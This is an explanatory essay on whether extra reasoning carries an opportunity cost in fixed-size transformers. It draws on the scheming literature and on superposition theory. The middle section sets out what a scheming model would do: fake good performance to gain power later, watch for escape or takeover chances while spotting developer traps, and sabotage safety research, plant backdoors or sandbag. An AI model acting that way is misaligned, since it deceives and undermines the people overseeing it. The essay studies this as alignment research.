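# The opportunity cost of extra reasoning in fixed-size neural networks

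## How can thinking cost anything in a network that always does the same amount of work?

A neural network is a program that carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Modern language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In a dense transformer, the plain form of the design, every layer uses all its weights to process every token, so an easy token takes as much arithmetic as a hard one. It is therefore puzzling how a piece of reasoning could cost anything, since leaving it out would not let the network finish sooner.

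This question comes up in a debate about schemers, which are AI models that perform well in training to achieve a goal beyond the training episode. A schemer needs extra reasoning, meaning internal computation that the training task doesn't require, such as reasoning about training or about long-term goals. Some researchers think this makes schemers less likely to emerge. If the extra reasoning takes no extra time, it must have some other disadvantage, and the usual proposal is that it occupies parts of the network that could have done something useful.

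### One token's path through a small transformer

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Suppose a toy transformer has four layers, 100 neurons in each layer and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, and the hundredth token of a text is "Barack".

The network first looks up a list of 25 numbers that represents "Barack". This list is the starting value of a vector that passes through all the layers, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the 25 numbers in the stream by 25 incoming weights, sums the results, and applies a simple function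 to the sum (one common choice turns negative values into zero). It then multiplies the output by 25 outgoing weights and adds the results to the stream. After the fourth layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the 25 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per vocabulary token. The scores are converted into probabilities, and "Obama" should get a high one. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a transformer can capture word pairs like this one on the direct path from the lookup to the unembedding, without using the layers.

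The shapes of the matrices settle how much arithmetic all this takes. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter from researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the rule: multiplying a vector by a matrix with N rows and P columns takes about 2NP operations, half of them multiplications. For the toy network the multiplications come to:

| Step | Multiplications |
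|---|---|
| Attention weights: four 25 × 25 matrices in each of 4 layers | 10,000 |
| Comparing the token with the 100 tokens so far and mixing in their information | 20,000 |
| MLP weights: 25 × 100 and 100 × 25 in each of 4 layers | 20,000 |
| Unembedding: 25 × 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 75,000 |

Nothing in the table depends on which token came in or on what the weights compute. If a neuron's output is zero, the hardware still multiplies that zero by 25 outgoing weights. The total would still be 75,000 if "Barack" were replaced with the last digit of a hard sum, or if every weight were replaced with a random number. The comparison step does take more operations for later tokens, but only because more tokens precede them. Leaving that step aside, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a rule of thumb that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*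 also recommends for networks that use each parameter once.

### What the weights compute, and how training sets them

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, describe the contents of the stream in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents as a direction in an activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of word vectors in which gender and royalty each have a direction, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" produces "queen". When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which introduces some error. This is called superposition.

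A circuit is a set of weights that computes new features from existing ones. A small circuit can need only one neuron. Its incoming weights might make it activate when the text is about American politics and the current token is a first name, and its outgoing weights might then add a direction that makes politicians' surnames more likely.

The network learns these circuits in training, which starts with random weights and reduces the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A model that gave "Obama" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss has no term for the amount of computation used. Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. After each batch of text, a backward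 pass calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, also regardless of what the weights compute.

### Why a preference for fast programs has no direct grip

The idea that extra reasoning counts against a model has roots in the theory of induction, where it takes the form of a speed prior. A prior is a rule that gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. In Ray Solomonoff's theory from the 1960s, the hypotheses are programs, and a program that is l bits long gets a weight of 2^(−l), so shorter programs get more weight. But a short program may take a very long time to run, and in 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that also penalises running time. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, restates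 the principle that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. Coin tosses can implement this prior. A program starts with a small allowance of steps, and whenever the allowance runs out, heads doubles it and tails ends the run. A program that needs 1,024 times the starting allowance therefore needs ten heads in a row.

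Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a close variant with a simpler formula. A program's weight is 2^(−l)/t, where l is its length in bits and t is the time it takes to produce the data, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of length does. They prove that as the data grow, only the fastest programs that reproduce the data still affect the prediction. Under such a prior, a program that considers its long-term prospects before doing its task gets less weight than an equally long program that starts the task immediately.

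Each possible setting of the toy network's weights can be treated as a program, and all of these programs take the same time t on a given text. A speed prior therefore divides every program's probability by t, which leaves their ranking unchanged and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The prior might still give a small network a higher probability than a large one, but the developer picks the size before training starts, and gradient descent only adjusts the weights of that one network.

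Some current architectures loosen the assumption of fixed work. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, cites Kimi K2, which picks 8 of 384 experts and so uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters on each token. A token's content determines which weights are used but not the amount of arithmetic, except in newer designs that let the number of active experts vary or include slots that compute nothing.

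Looped transformers depart further from the standard case because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and each token can in principle stop after a different number of loops. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a small looped transformer and then halted each token once its output had stopped changing. This took an average of 4.94 loops per token and matched the quality of running eight loops on every token. In such a network, a longer train of thought would take more time. But Logan's training did not penalise extra loops, so even there gradient descent did not directly favour quick thinking.

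The most common exception is the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), every frontier model now does this, and providers sell the amount of reasoning as a setting. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and multiplies its output tokens by about 2.5. Written reasoning therefore takes extra time and money. In a dense model, however, each token still comes from a forward pass in which the amount of arithmetic does not depend on the content. The puzzle about cost concerns reasoning inside that pass.

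### Opportunity cost and the three things that reasoning uses up

Economists measure the cost of a choice by the value of the best alternative it rules out. A shop owner who stores old furniture in a spare room pays no extra rent, but gives up the rent a tenant would have paid. For a neural network, the opportunity cost of extra reasoning is how much the loss would have improved if the same capacity had been put to its best other use. If L(C) is the lowest loss that training can reach with capacity C devoted to the task, and the extra reasoning takes up an amount c, its opportunity cost is L(C − c) − L(C). This is zero if the network has capacity to spare, or if the reasoning runs entirely on circuits that the task requires anyway.

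Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether training will produce schemers, follows earlier writers in calling the burden of extra reasoning a "speed cost", but doubts the label because the reasoning may have to be encoded in the weights or may need extra machinery. Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways in which speed or simplicity could matter. Training might favour the property for its own sake, or only because it helps the model get more reward. Carlsmith's example of the second favours schemers: a model with a simpler goal can store it in fewer parameters and use the ones it saves to perform better. Opportunity cost works the same way but counts against schemers, because the capacity they use for extra reasoning can't be used to improve performance. This argument doesn't assume that training favours speed for its own sake.

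The reasoning competes for three kinds of resources, of which parameters are the most general. The toy network has 55,000 parameters in its layers and unembedding, and the weights that encode how to recognise a training environment cannot freely be set to encode something else, such as the surnames of minor politicians.

Directions in the residual stream are scarcer than neurons. What a layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. An intermediate result computed in the first layer and used in the fourth takes up room in the stream in between. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. The researchers saw hints that some neurons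 and attention heads clear space by reading old information and writing its negative, which is consistent with a crowded stream. However, they also found that in large models the token embedding and unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, leaving the rest free for the layers.

Each layer also has a limited number of neurons, and an MLP needs the simple function inside each one to compute anything other than a weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron in the third layer can use results from the first two layers but not from the fourth, so an unused neuron late in the network can't help a circuit whose output an earlier layer needs.

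### One wasted neuron in a hundred

Suppose one of the 100 neurons in the toy network's third layer computes whether the text looks like training data, and writes the answer along a direction that no later layer reads and that doesn't affect the scores, so its work never affects the loss. In a twin network, all 100 neurons help predict the next token. Both networks perform 75,000 multiplications on "Barack" and answer equally fast, but only the twin uses that neuron's 50 weights, 1% of the MLP weights in its layer, for prediction.

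The opportunity cost of a wasted neuron depends on what the neuron would otherwise have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer of 100 neurons lowers the loss by 0.3 nats per token, or an average of 0.003 nats per neuron. If one neuron is wasted, the network would ideally give up only the least valuable of the hundred jobs. That job might be worth 0.0005 nats, which would then be the opportunity cost. It could be far smaller in a network with millions of neurons, or larger if the reasoning needs many neurons in several layers.

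Training may or may not reclaim the wasted neuron. Gradient descent doesn't compare the network with its twin; it uses only how the loss would respond to small changes in the present weights. Small changes to the neuron's incoming weights don't affect the loss, because nothing uses its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. The gradient for its outgoing weights may not be. If turning the neuron's output slightly towards a direction that later layers read would improve predictions, gradient descent will make that turn, and the neuron will begin to acquire a use. If the improvement is tiny, random variation between batches of text may swamp it.

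The argument that extra reasoning counts against schemers therefore depends on how much that reasoning raises the loss and whether training responds to an increase of that size. The fixed amount of arithmetic doesn't settle either question.

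## Which extra reasoning is said to be costly, and what is the argument?

The argument about extra reasoning compares schemers with other kinds of model that could perform well in training. *Scheming AIs* defines a training-gamer as an AI that understands the process that trains it and aims for reward, meaning whatever feedback signal training uses to update the model. A schemer is a training-gamer that seeks reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its situation.

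A schemer's goal lies beyond the episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins in a short game. Carlsmith calls a model that wants the coins themselves a training saint. Another model might want only the reward. A schemer might want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible in a hundred years, and collect coins because it expects training to change any model that doesn't collect them. All three models collect the coins, but only the schemer has to connect them to a goal outside the game.

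Like a schemer, a model that wants reward for its own sake has to reason about what the grader will score highly, and this can improve its performance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about the grader over a run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens highly scored outputs. Such reasoning isn't extra when it raises reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a further piece of computation that only the schemer needs, since the schemer seeks reward only because, and only as long as, this serves its long-term goal.

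### Deciding, checking and undermining

Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three kinds. To decide to perform well, the model has to reason backwards from its long-term goal. Power would allow it to make more paperclips, and a model that does badly now is unlikely to get power, so it should collect the coins. This conclusion depends on predictions, such as whether good performance will stop training from changing the model's goal and whether a later takeover would succeed. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) describes this reasoning as at least a couple of extra steps compared with a model that starts on the task directly. The model might repeat these steps on every input, or reach the conclusion once and store it.

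A schemer also has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, because the answer changes with its situation. The checks must be frequent enough to catch real opportunities and accurate enough to reject traps, since developers may stage fake opportunities to see what the model does. Developers may also run honest tests, such as giving the model computing resources to use as it likes, and a schemer then has to decide whether to reveal its goal.

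Early undermining means working against human control before any escape. A model might hide backdoors in the code it writes, sabotage safety research or deliberately underperform. It has to work out how to do the damage and how to hide it, which involves judging whether anyone will notice, preparing excuses and keeping its cover story consistent. This reasoning is optional, because a schemer can avoid sabotage and behave exactly like a reward-seeker until an opportunity arrives. Similarly, a spy in the Manhattan Project would have found it easier to pose as a loyal employee than to sabotage the bomb.

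Undermining also lowers reward directly when it makes the model's work worse, so training would discourage it even if the reasoning behind it used none of the network's limited resources. But a schemer that never undermines anything is less dangerous, and its good work on safety research may help humans prevent the takeover it is waiting for.

### The reply that scheming is easy

A sufficiently capable model might find all of this trivial. Carlsmith says the people who worry most about schemers tend to expect low costs, a view labeled "scheming is easy". On this view, the model only has to notice that it will achieve more if it avoids modification and gains power later, and that it can do this by performing well in training. A sophisticated model can easily tell real opportunities from traps, and it can get away with sabotage when supervision is weak and refrain when supervision is strong.

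Carlsmith finds this fairly plausible for the decision to perform well, less plausible for the checks and least plausible for early undermining, at least in models only somewhat better than humans. The checks resemble judging whether to start a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, control much of the news and constantly try to trick people into committing crimes. A model that thinks too much about them risks a lower score because it isn't giving its full capacity to the task.

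A cautious schemer could instead wait for an unmistakable signal. In Paul Christiano's example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose factors nobody has published. Checking for them might take little reasoning, but the model may help humans close off its escape routes before such a clear signal appears.

Deception takes effort among humans too. A murderer has to invent an account of the night of the murder and keep it consistent, which is harder than recalling the night as an innocent suspect can. Carlsmith reports a similar difficulty in werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their role. The deceptive players have to imagine what an honest player would say while pursuing a different aim. The disadvantage shrinks when the deceiver is much more capable than the audience, as when an adult plays against children. How easily a model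 can scheme therefore depends partly on how much more capable it is than the people and AI tools that monitor it.

Even an easy inference can take up capacity. A language model easily recognises a first name, but it still needs weights to do so. Even if the schemer's reasoning is easy, it avoids the opportunity cost only if it can run on circuits that the schemer's tasks require anyway. This is more plausible for a model that already makes plans.

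### Lower reward or a separate preference

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways speed or simplicity could matter. In the "contributors to reward" frame, they matter only through their effect on reward. In the "extra criteria" frame, training also favours them independently of that effect. Researchers often call such a preference an inductive bias, meaning anything apart from the data that makes a learning process arrive at one solution rather than another.

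Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that these are two views of the same question. Suppose training minimises L + λK, where L is the loss, K is some other property such as complexity, and λ is K's weight. One can ask which model has the lowest loss for a given K, or which has the lowest K for a given loss, and with the right constants both questions have the same answer.

Carlsmith doubts that this makes the distinction irrelevant. If a house buyer looks very hard for the cheapest house and also has some poorly understood tastes, price is the better guide to their choice. Similarly, the reward frame only requires comparing losses, while the separate-preference frame requires some idea of what K is and how large λ is. If K is the running time of a forward pass, it is the same for every setting of the weights, so λK has no effect on which setting is chosen.

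Opportunity cost is part of the reward frame, and so is the point that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other purposes. Carlsmith finds the second point the most compelling explanation of why simplicity would matter in training.

Scheming might also hurt a model's performance in ways beyond using up capacity for a few extra inferences. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other is waiting for a payment that he will spend on paperclips. The one who loves it may well stack better, because he has filled his mind with tastes and rules of thumb about bricks. Similarly, a model with its machinery focused on reward might outperform one focused on a distant goal, although Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight.

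Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that speed may lead training to favour reward-seekers, which skip a step of reasoning, over schemers. Training may also favour a collection of situation-specific habits over both, because habits are faster still. But a schemer could use the same habits and keep its long-term goal for unfamiliar situations. It would then do its extra reasoning less often, though any circuits that exist only for that reasoning would still take up weights.

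### The dispute over networks of a fixed size

In a talk, Hubinger treats extra reasoning as a matter of speed, and argues that a deceptive model is slower than an honest one but no more complex. The deceptive model's weights only have to specify some simple long-term goal, because the model works out what its developers want each time it runs. It holds that conclusion in its activations, the temporary values that the network computes for an input, so the conclusion takes up no room in the weights. Hubinger acknowledges that a network's size usually sets only a hard limit on how many steps an algorithm can take, so an algorithm that fits gains nothing by being shorter.

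A later exchange was about whether such preferences apply to neural networks at all. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals lead to scheming. They say the same logic implies that networks should memorise their training data and fail on anything new, since far more functions do that than generalise, but trained networks usually generalise.

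Hubinger replied in the comments that the essay misused the mathematics, and that a proper count includes every way of writing a program, even versions with useless extra code, which makes simple programs very common. One of the essay's authors answered that deep learning searches over the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, not over programs of varying length, so Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and priors over circuits don't apply. Hubinger said that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, and the author asked for an example.

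Another comment on the essay gives such an example for simplicity rather than speed. It describes a network with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. If a lookup table of the training data fills half of it, the other 4 million bits can take any values, so 2^4,000,000 different networks contain that table. A program of 8,000 bits would leave 7,992,000 bits free, so vastly more networks of the same size would contain it. No similar count works for running time, because all these networks can take equally long to run. The critics are therefore right about speed priors in the strict sense, but there could still be a preference for simplicity.

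Such a preference could still count against extra reasoning because the reasoning takes up space. Each additional bit that a schemer's reasoning requires would halve the number of networks that contain it. This affects the outcome only if training tends to find the more numerous kinds of network. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who report that random initial weights favour simple functions, but he has not looked into this work in depth.

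*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* mentions another candidate, a circuit-size prior, which counts the gates and wires in the network when it is rewritten as a Boolean circuit. Two networks of the same size could differ on this measure if the rewriting leaves out neurons that do nothing. However, the loss doesn't include circuit size, so any influence of circuit size on gradient descent would need a separate explanation.

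Developers could impose a preference for speed by choosing the smallest network that fits the training data. Hubinger expects this to work poorly and cites an experiment with language models of different sizes on a translation task. Error on new text peaked at about the size just large enough to fit the training text, and fell again in larger models. Carlsmith notes Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit all their training data. This evidence is about choosing a network's size, but opportunity cost arises within a network whose size is already fixed.

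### Ten steps out of 10,000

Schemers might also save capacity by having simpler goals. A very wide range of goals can motivate scheming, so training could produce one that is unusually simple to represent, while an honest assistant needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly. Carlsmith therefore tries to work out whether the extra reasoning uses more capacity than the simpler goal saves.

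Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another) on each input. The model spends at least ten of these steps deciding to perform well before it begins to pursue reward. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1% of the compute that could have gone towards getting reward. Checking for a chance to escape would take more compute.

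To estimate the size of the goal, Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter model has learned 10,000 or more concepts about as complex as honesty, which together occupy no more than 1% of its parameters, or 10 billion. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the network.

Even a million parameters is probably too high an estimate of the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. A model that already has the concept only needs a pointer to it as a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the more complex goal takes at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

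Carlsmith guesses that losing 0.1% of compute outweighs saving 0.0001% of parameters, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and doubts that training would be sensitive to either difference.

### What changes if the reasoning runs alongside the task

The two percentages refer to different resources, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't show which loss is worse. In this imaginary network, however, both losses can be measured in parameters. With 10,000 steps spread over 1,000 layers, a ten-step delay leaves one layer idle, and each layer has a billion of the trillion parameters. The delay therefore wastes a billion parameters, while the simpler goal saves at most a million. Carlsmith's conclusion holds if parameters in different places are about equally useful and the task really has to wait.

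That assumption is doubtful. A layer applies all its neurons to the residual stream at once, so some neurons can work on the decision to perform well while others work on the task. In the coin game, a schemer and a reward-seeker both have to see where the coins are and find a route to them, and both can do this without a reason to want the coins. The schemer needs its decision only when it chooses whether to follow the route, which could happen near the last layer. Carlsmith acknowledges this limit, crediting Ryan Greenblatt with the point, and adds that the calculation may not apply to models that can remember an earlier decision.

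If the reasoning runs in parallel, how much other computation it displaces depends on how much of each layer's width it occupies. Suppose the network has the usual proportions, with d numbers in the residual stream and 4d neurons per layer. Each layer then has 4d² attention weights and 8d² MLP weights, or 12d² in total. If a layer has a billion weights, d is about 9,100, and the layer has about 36,500 neurons, each with about 18,000 incoming and outgoing weights in total.

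| Use of capacity | Parameters | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| One whole layer, idle while the task waits | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 1,000 neurons that reason alongside the task | 18 million | 0.0018% |
| 55 neurons that reason alongside the task | 1 million | 0.0001% |
| One neuron that reasons alongside the task | 18,000 | 0.0000018% |
| A complex concept stored only for use as a goal (upper bound) | 1 million | 0.0001% |
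| A pointer to a concept that the model already has (upper bound) | 50 | 0.000000005% |

Reasoning that runs in parallel uses more parameters than storing a complex concept only if it needs more than about 55 neurons of its own. These would probably lie in several layers, because each MLP applies its simple function only once and a chain of ten inferences can't easily fit into one layer. But even a single neuron uses about 360 times as many parameters as a pointer, so the extra reasoning may still use more than a simpler goal saves if it needs any new neurons at all. The size of the opportunity cost is much less certain. It could be 0.1% of the network if the task has to wait, or less than a thousandth of that if a few dozen neurons are enough.

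If an early layer reaches the decision and a late layer uses it, the reasoning also takes up room in the residual stream. One full dimension out of 9,100 is about 0.011% of the stream, which is roughly a hundred times the share of the network's parameters in those 55 neurons. But the decision may need less than a full dimension, because features can overlap.

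## How does a network share its width among more features than it has dimensions?

A vector of 9,100 numbers, such as the residual stream of the trillion-parameter network above, can have at most 9,100 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If every feature needed such a direction, the 9,101st feature would have to replace an existing one. Superposition lets the network represent more features by allowing their directions to overlap, which causes some interference. How much capacity extra reasoning takes from the task therefore depends on how much its features interfere with others when they share directions.

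### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features, X, Y and Z, in a vector of two numbers. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The stored vector is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its feature's value. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's arrow, multiplying them number by number and adding the results. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −1/2.

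*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through this example. If only X is active, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The network then applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, exactly matching the original features. The same holds for any other positive value of X.

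If X and Y both have a value of 1, the readouts after the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right features appear but at half their strength. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel out and the stored vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no later computation can tell these two cases apart.

The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and has a value of 1 when active. A network that stores X and Y at right angles and ignores Z has a squared error of 1 whenever Z is active, so its average error is p. The three-arrow network has an error of 1/2 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If p is 1%, the average error is 0.01 for the network that ignores Z and about 0.00015 for the three-arrow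 network. If p is 50%, the three-arrow network does slightly worse, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

The ReLU is essential to this result. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. With a ReLU, the readout captures nearly all of each feature's variance when the features are rare, but the best readout without one captures only half, however rare they are.

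Small networks learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. When all features were active all the time, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them, with their directions arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers suspect that some of this geometry is specific to their toy model.

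### How much interference is unavoidable

From here on, d is the number of features and m is the number of dimensions. If feature j has the value f_j and the direction w_j, with length 1, the stored vector h is the sum of all the f_j w_j. Reading feature i gives

w_i · h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j.

The first term is the correct value. The sum is the cross-talk from the other active features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with feature i.

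When features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The squared lengths of the d directions add up to d, and this total is spread over m axes. Multiplying out the dot products shows that the squares of all of them, including each direction's dot product with itself, add up to at least the sum of the squares of the m amounts on the axes. That sum is smallest when every axis has the same amount, d/m, which makes it m(d/m)² = d²/m. The dot products of the directions with themselves account for d of this. The overlaps between different features must therefore satisfy

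Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1.5. The three arrows have six overlaps, counting each pair in both orders. The square of each overlap is 1/4, so the squares add up to 1.5 and meet the bound exactly.

Dividing the bound by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, this is about 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 1/√m. In a stream with 9,100 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.0100 with 100,000 features and 0.0104 with a million. Adding features therefore hardly changes the typical overlap.

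A feature overlaps more with its closest neighbours than with a typical feature, but this overlap also grows slowly as the number of features increases. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark made of artificial features, uses a measure of pairwise overlap that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. Its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.15, which *SynthSAEBench* compares to a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions.

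A network can get near the lower bound on cross-talk without arranging its features carefully. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that random directions come within 0.05% of the bound. They also examined 40 matrices from trained models, most of them produced by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many feature directions. All 40 had more cross-talk than random directions would, at 0.6% to 20% above the bound. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.7% of the bound, so the excess seems to come from what the models learned.

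The cross-talk on a given input depends on how many features are active. If k features are active with values of about 1, each changes the readout of another feature by about 1/√m and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. These changes partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so their sum is typically about √k times the size of one change, or √(k/m). Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the same estimate, with an average squared cross-talk of about k/m. With 100 active features in 9,100 dimensions, the typical cross-talk is about 0.1, a tenth of an active feature's own value.

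If all 100 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.05 and obscure the feature. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that when k features are active at once, a width proportional to k times the logarithm of the total number of features is enough to read a given input accurately with high probability. Guaranteeing accuracy for every possible combination of k features, including the worst case, requires a width that grows roughly with k². For random directions and no other noise, Vompa's formula implies that 9,100 dimensions can hold a million features, 59 of them active at once, with a 99% chance that every readout is within 0.5 of the correct value.

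These formulas roughly estimate how much a stored reasoning feature disturbs the others. A feature that is active on every input raises k by one, which increases the typical cross-talk by about 0.5% if 100 features are already active. A feature that is active on one input in 1,000 adds a thousandth as much to the average squared cross-talk. Neither estimate includes any interference from the computation that produces the feature.

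### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

The width that a feature takes up can be expressed as a fraction of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. If no other direction overlaps with w_i, the fraction is 1 and the feature has a whole dimension to itself. Overlaps make the denominator larger and the capacity smaller, and a feature with no direction at all has a capacity of 0. In the three-arrow example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Two features that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and five features arranged as a pentagon have 2/5 each.

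In all these cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that they can never add up to more. Elhage and colleagues had earlier called the same quantity "feature dimensionality". Their formula looks different, but Shi and colleagues point out that multiplying its numerator and denominator by the squared length of w_i gives the one above.

Capacity can express how much of the network's width extra reasoning takes up. If a million features shared a stream with 9,100 dimensions equally, each would have a capacity of 0.0091. A reasoning feature might take up anywhere from that much to a full dimension, depending on how well it tolerates overlap with other features. Capacity describes only the geometry, and doesn't determine how accurately later layers can read the feature or whether they use it.

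### The price of capacity

Total capacity is limited, so extra capacity for one feature has to come from another. Scherlis and colleagues work out which allocation gives the lowest loss. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls per unit of capacity added to that feature. Suppose features 1 and 2 both have partial capacity, and a small amount ε is moved from 1 to 2. The loss rises by ε times feature 1's marginal benefit and falls by ε times feature 2's. If feature 2 has the higher marginal benefit, the move lowers the loss, so the original allocation wasn't the best one.

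At the best allocation no such move can help, so all partly represented features have the same marginal benefit. This common value is the price of capacity. A feature with a whole dimension can't receive any more, so its marginal benefit may stay above the price. A feature with no capacity has nothing to give up, and its marginal benefit may lie below the price. The result is:

- Features whose marginal benefit exceeds the price even at full capacity get a whole dimension.
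- Features whose marginal benefit starts below the price get nothing.
- All other features get capacity until their marginal benefit has fallen to the price.

This argument assumes that more capacity never increases the loss and that the network can divide its total capacity among features in any way. Partial capacity also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. If returns increase, concentrating capacity is always better, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

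For a numerical example, Scherlis and colleagues' toy model can be solved exactly. The task is to output a weighted sum of the squares of many inputs, using fewer neurons than there are inputs. Each input is a feature, its weight in the sum is its importance v, and each neuron squares a weighted combination of the inputs. The solution also depends on the kurtosis κ, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value after scaling its variance to 1. Kurtosis is high for rarely active features, whose values are usually zero and occasionally large. Their equations give a marginal benefit of

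2 [(κ − 1)v / ((κ − 3)C + 2)]².

Let κ be 11, which corresponds to features that are active on about one input in six. The marginal benefit is then 2[5v/(4C + 1)]². Suppose four features with different importances compete for two dimensions:

| Feature | Importance | Marginal benefit at zero capacity | Marginal benefit at full capacity | Best capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 800 | 32 | 1 |
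| 2 | 1.4 | 98 | 3.92 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |

The cutoff is a marginal benefit of 8 per unit of capacity. Feature 1 gets a whole dimension because even its last bit of capacity has a marginal benefit of 32. Features 2 and 3 split the other dimension so that each has a marginal benefit of 8. Feature 4 gets nothing because even its first bit would have a marginal benefit of only 2.

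Now suppose that extra reasoning takes up a tenth of a dimension. Features 2 and 3 then share 0.9 dimensions, and the lowest possible loss rises from 5.00 to 5.86. The opportunity cost is therefore 0.86, slightly more than the price times the amount of capacity (0.8), because the price rises as capacity becomes scarcer. If the reasoning took up a whole dimension, the loss would rise by about 21, far more than the price of 8, because the network would lose half its width. One dimension out of 9,100 is a much smaller share, so the price should give a better estimate in that case.

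By this rule, a feature that doesn't help with the task should get no capacity if that capacity would be of any use elsewhere. But the rule describes the best possible network, and training may not reach it. In a schemer, the decision to perform well also drives the behaviour that earns reward, so deleting that decision alone could make the model worse. The relevant comparison is with a different network that performs the task without that decision.

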